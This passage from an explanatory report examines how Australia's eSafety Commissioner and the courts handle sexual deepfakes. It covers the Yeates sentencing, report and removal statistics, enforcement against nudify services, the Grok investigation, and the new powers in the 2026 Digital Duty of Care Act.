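This was close to the example prosecutors had given the Senate, in which an ordinary photograph supplies the victim's face. Turnbull reported in *Australian pleads guilty to creating deepfake porn in landmark case* that Yeates had faced 20 federal charges before he admitted four offences. By his sentencing there were five, according to The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026): two for creating sexual material that he shared without consent, two for using a carriage service to harass or offend, and one for making personal data available.

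On 27 October 2026 Judge Anne Barnett sentenced him to two years and three months in prison but suspended the whole term on condition that he enter a three-year good behaviour bond. The judge treated the offending as particularly serious because the material could reach a very large audience and stay online indefinitely. His age, guilty plea, remorse, mental health diagnoses, treatment and lack of earlier offences counted in his favour. The judge also ordered him to give up his phone and laptop and to pay the victim's medical expenses, whereas a civil penalty would have gone to the Commonwealth.

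Yeates was the first person prosecuted and the first convicted under the new law. Rotondo's jail sentence came from other charges. There seems to be no published total of charges or convictions under the Act, so it is hard to tell how often police use it or whether it deters anyone. A conviction also doesn't remove every copy of an image. Judge Barnett said the victim "remains frightened the content you created will resurface".

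## How far does enforcement reach the sites and tools behind the images?

Court cases like Rotondo's are rare, so eSafety's handling of the thousands of reports it receives each year is a better test of its reach. Its success rate looks high but covers only images that someone has reported. eSafety has had more trouble with sites that refuse to cooperate and with the services that generate the images.

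### What the success rate counts

eSafety received 6,596 reports of image-based abuse in 2024–25, according to the joint annual report by ACMA and eSafety (2025). (ACMA is the communications regulator, which employs eSafety's staff.) That was 9% fewer than the roughly 7,270 of the year before, and well below the peak of 9,060 in 2022–23. Reports then rose again. Briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, published in eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026), give a figure of 3,843 for the last six months of 2025, up 34% on the same months of 2024.

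Very few of these reports are recorded as deepfakes. In 2024–25 eSafety put 52, or 0.9% of the total, in the category "digitally altered intimate images", and another 33 in a category for intimate content "appearing to depict" someone. From July to December 2025 it counted 55 reports of altered images, up from 25 a year earlier but still only about 1.4% of reports.

The true share may be higher, since a deepfake could also fit a broader category such as images posted online. Many victims probably never report the abuse. The survey eSafety cited to the Senate would imply hundreds of thousands of Australian victims if its results held for all adults.

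In September 2025, eSafety said that reports of altered images from under-18s had more than doubled in 18 months, compared with the total for the previous seven years. Four in five of these reports involved female targets. By contrast, males made 58% of all image-based abuse reports in 2024–25.

eSafety claimed a successful outcome in 96.2% of the cases in which it finalised action that year. "Success" includes getting an image removed, but also giving someone a remedial direction or referring the matter to police, neither of which necessarily takes anything offline. The rate also leaves out complaints on which eSafety took no action, and copies that nobody reported.

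Inman Grant and her office have sometimes described the rate as if it measured removals alone. In June, eSafety (2025) quoted her as claiming success in removing harmful material in "up to 98 per cent" of image-based abuse cases. A year later, eSafety told victims of sexual extortion that it had "a 98% success rate in getting it down".

The briefing notes give a lower rate. In the second half of 2025, eSafety sent platforms 567 informal notifications about intimate images, and 75% of them (about 425) led to removal. The two rates could both be correct, because a site that ignores one notification may respond to the next, or its host may act instead. But the 75% figure includes only removals, so it is a better guide to the results of eSafety's informal requests.

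The number of notifications is small beside the number of reports mainly because over half of reports concern threats, not posted images. Formal orders are much rarer still, as a table in eSafety's *LOG 183 Document Set* (2026) shows:

| Period | Complaints | Informal notifications | Removal notices | Remedial directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 4,589 | 3,478 | 2 | 4 |
| 2022–23 | 9,765 | 4,547 | 15 | 5 |
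| 2023–24 | 7,570 | 863 | 4 | 3 |
| 2024–25 | 6,279 | 775 | 1 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,930 | 574 | 0 | 1 |

These totals differ somewhat from those in the annual report, whose 2024–25 figure seems to include 317 objection notices. Over the whole period, the Commissioner issued one removal notice for about every 465 informal notifications, so almost all removals depend on platforms cooperating voluntarily.

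That approach may have a legal weakness. In February 2025 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled on an alert that eSafety had sent to X about a woman's post. eSafety had decided that the post did not meet the threshold for adult cyber abuse and had only asked X to check it against its own rules. The tribunal found that the alert was in effect a formal removal notice, which the woman could challenge. The Commissioner appealed to the Full Court of the Federal Court, which was due to hear the case that November.

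eSafety has since stopped using the term "informal requests". It now calls them "complaint notifications", because, as eSafety's *LOG 164 Document Set* (2026) explains, they inform platforms about content and do not direct them to act. If the tribunal's reasoning extended to intimate images, people who post them might be able to contest the alerts that eSafety relies on for quick removal.

### Where removal fails

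Pornography sites account for most of eSafety's failed attempts to have images removed, especially sites that specialise in hacked, leaked or "exposed" images. Many list no contact details and hide where they are hosted, so eSafety has nobody to send a notice to. Other sites run automatically, using software to copy images from elsewhere, and have no human moderator to read complaints. The briefing notes also mention uncooperative message boards, archive sites, file-sharing services and hosts based overseas. eSafety asks regulators and other partners abroad for help with these.

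When a site will not remove an image, eSafety can ask search engines to delist it. The image stays online, but people searching for the victim's name are less likely to find it. The Commissioner can also order delisting through a link deletion notice, but this power has covered only class 1 material, which is content so extreme that Australia's classification system has banned it or probably would. Ordinary pornography falls into a lower class, so the power would not cover most sexual deepfakes of adults. The Commissioner issued 15 link deletion notices between 2022 and 2025.

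Removing an image also does little to stop a determined poster. Employees of Collective Shout, a group that campaigned against sexually violent video games, made 11 image-based abuse complaints after people began harassing them online in 2025. Three complaints led to removals, four concerned the same material, which was already gone, and most of the others fell outside the scheme. eSafety received another complaint in January 2026. By then it was trying to identify the person responsible, with help from a police cybercrime centre that had its own criminal investigation.

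Some harmful deepfakes fall outside the scheme because they are not sexual. eSafety told a parliamentary inquiry that a face swap or fake dance video "may still cause deep distress", but that the regulator might be unable to seek its removal, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026).

### Offenders without money, or out of reach

The Australian Federal Police Association objects that civil penalties do little to an offender with no money. This objection is even stronger when the offender is abroad, as Rotondo's replies from the Philippines showed. eSafety answers that its main purpose is to get images down, which does not require finding the poster or making them pay. That is a fair answer for an image on a cooperative platform, but a much weaker one for a leak site with a hidden owner, where eSafety may be unable to reach either the poster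 or the host.

eSafety does have powers to find people. In 2024–25 it issued 83 notices requiring someone to hand over a user's identity or contact details, and 32 requiring a person to attend an examination. Those figures cover all its complaints schemes, so they do not show how often it tried to identify people who posted intimate images.

No published study appears to measure whether Australia's civil penalties deter image-based abuse. Clare McGlynn's evidence in the Rotondo case was about what may influence people's behaviour in general. Trends in reports can't establish whether the penalties work as a deterrent either. Reports of altered images more than doubled in the half-year when the court penalised Rotondo, but nearly half of that period came before the judgment, and publicity about a case can encourage more victims to come forward.

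### Rules for the companies that make the tools

Inman Grant has argued that the burden of preventing misuse should fall on AI companies, not on victims who must find and report images. A removal notice deals with one image after the harm has begun, while a nudify service can produce any number of new ones. Her office calls the alternative "safety by design", meaning that companies build in protections before releasing a product. She also thinks regulators should be able to check whether those protections work. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reported her view that companies' policies and assurances are not enough to establish this.

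Until the 2026 reforms, her main tools for this were industry codes and standards under the Online Safety Act. Industry associations draft the codes and the Commissioner registers them. If she finds a draft too weak, she can write a binding standard herself. There are two sets:

- The **unlawful material** rules require services to guard against class 1 material, including child sexual abuse and pro-terror content. The standard that covers websites and many AI services took effect in December 2024, and eSafety held off enforcing it until June 2025.
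- The **age-restricted material** codes aim to keep children away from pornography and other adult content. Since 9 March 2026 they have required the riskiest AI services, including nudify services, to check that users are adults.

Both sets of rules leave adult victims largely unprotected. eSafety acknowledged in its briefing notes that the unlawful material rules "cannot be used to address systemic issues related to image-based abuse involving adults". The age-restricted codes control who can use a service or see its output, but do not stop the service from generating a fake nude of an adult. A nudify service that verified its customers' ages and blocked pictures of children could therefore continue to generate fake nudes of women under these rules.

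### Action against nudify services

eSafety's first formal action against a nudify provider came on 2 September 2025, when it warned a UK-based company for breaching the unlawful material standard. The company lacked safeguards against making child sexual exploitation material. Its services offered "young" as well as "adult" images and advertised that they could nudify "any girl". In November eSafety announced that the company had withdrawn three services from Australia, where they had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month. eSafety did not name them, to avoid sending more people to them.

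The withdrawal did not last. In May 2026 eSafety said that the three services had relaunched under a new owner, with extra safety measures that included mandatory age checks. It had by then moved against another major service, giving it 14 days to meet its obligations. If it failed to do so, eSafety could ask a court for a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million and order search engines to delist the site. (The maximum is indexed, and eSafety put it at A$54.6 million for the unlawful material rules in July.)

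On 26 June eSafety announced that three more nudifying services had withdrawn from Australia. This time it had acted under the age-restricted material codes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued statement confirming three AI powered nudifying services withdrew* (2026). eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* added that in early June the regulator had sent another provider a direction to comply, and that the company had promised to do so within three weeks. By October, eight of the most widely used services had either left Australia or introduced age restrictions and stricter standards, The Queenslander reported.

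These results came quickly for a regulator dealing with foreign companies, and none of the eight cases seems to have needed a court. They matter most in schools, where eSafety says many recent cases have occurred and where it has helped to introduce a reporting system. Michael West Media's *Deepfake AIs shut down as beefed-up social ban looms* (2026) quotes Inman Grant as saying that age checks were "by no means a silver bullet".

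Adult victims gain much less. A service that returns with age checks can still sell fake nudes of adult women to adult customers. One that leaves Australia can still serve people elsewhere who upload photographs of Australians. A block on Australian users would not have stopped Rotondo, who posted from the Philippines.

### The Grok investigation

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, raised the same problem on a much larger platform. In January 2026, eSafety began investigating xAI under the unlawful material standard after reports that people had used Grok to create child sexual exploitation material. It was already investigating X, where some of the images had appeared.

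eSafety itself had received few complaints. Three people reported image-based abuse involving Grok between 2 and 6 January. Two of the images had gone by the time staff looked. The third was an intimate image that was still online, and X removed it after eSafety sent an alert. Another 18 complaints went to the team that handles illegal content, but none of the material it could assess met the class 1 threshold.

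eSafety could have individual fakes of adults taken down, but it could investigate Grok's safeguards only in relation to unlawful material such as child abuse images. It also could not ban Grok. The Federal Court can order a service to stop operating in Australia, but only if the service has broken a civil penalty provision twice and poses a significant risk to community safety. By late January eSafety had asked both companies for information, and both investigations were still open.

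### What the 2026 Act changes

The government promised in September 2025 to restrict nudify services, and published a draft bill a year later. Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Act 2026 on 25 November, after a deal between the government and the Greens. In *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), communications minister Anika Wells is quoted calling it the country's "most seismic and significant" online safety reform. Most of the Act concerns a general duty on online services to keep users safe, but several changes directly concern image-based abuse.

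The Commissioner can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites that are, in Telecompaper's summary, "predominantly designed or used to generate fake nude images". That description covers images of adults as well as children, so the power appears to close the gap that left adult victims out. Before the change, she could order an app store to remove an app only if it helped people post class 1 material, and by the end of 2025 she had never done so.

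Blocking may prove the more useful of the two powers. Under the Act's existing scheme for extremely violent material, the Commissioner sends blocking notices to internet providers. If the new notices work the same way, she will be able to have providers block a site whose owner ignores her. People could still get around the block with a virtual private network, which disguises their location.

The word "predominantly" limits the new notices. They would probably not cover a general chatbot such as Grok, even if many users made fake nudes with it, because most people use it for other things. eSafety would have to rely on the wider duty of care instead. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the September draft, explained that the new regime would replace the existing codes and standards, including those eSafety has used against nudify services.

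The Act also speeds up takedowns of online abuse, though perhaps not of intimate images, which recipients of a removal notice already had to take down within 24 hours. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's (2026) report on the bill discusses changes to removal notices for cyberbullying and adult cyber abuse, changes to link deletion notices, and new notices for fake nude material.

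Maximum penalties for platforms rise to as much as 5% of global revenue. That is a serious threat to a company the size of Meta, but less of one to a nudify operator with hidden owners and no assets in Australia, who may never pay. Victims may also gain a clearer way to seek compensation, which eSafety's scheme does not offer, by suing social media companies whose design or operation harmed them.

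The nudify notices and the higher penalties for ignoring removal notices are already in force, according to Telecompaper. The start date for the general duty of care is less clear.

Civil-liberties concerns have centred on that duty. Mallesons warned that its breadth might chill free expression. The nudify powers are harder to criticise on this ground because they target services that mainly make fake nudes, which few people would defend as speech. A dispute is more likely over a general image editor that becomes popular for making fake nudes. Its owner could argue that a block would deprive other customers of a lawful tool. The "predominantly" test offers some protection against that, but it is also why the power is so narrow.

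Inman Grant may not be the one who decides how to use these powers. *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) described her in October as the "outgoing" Commissioner and reported that a committee might take over enforcement of the new duty. The government does not appear to have announced her departure date or named a successor.
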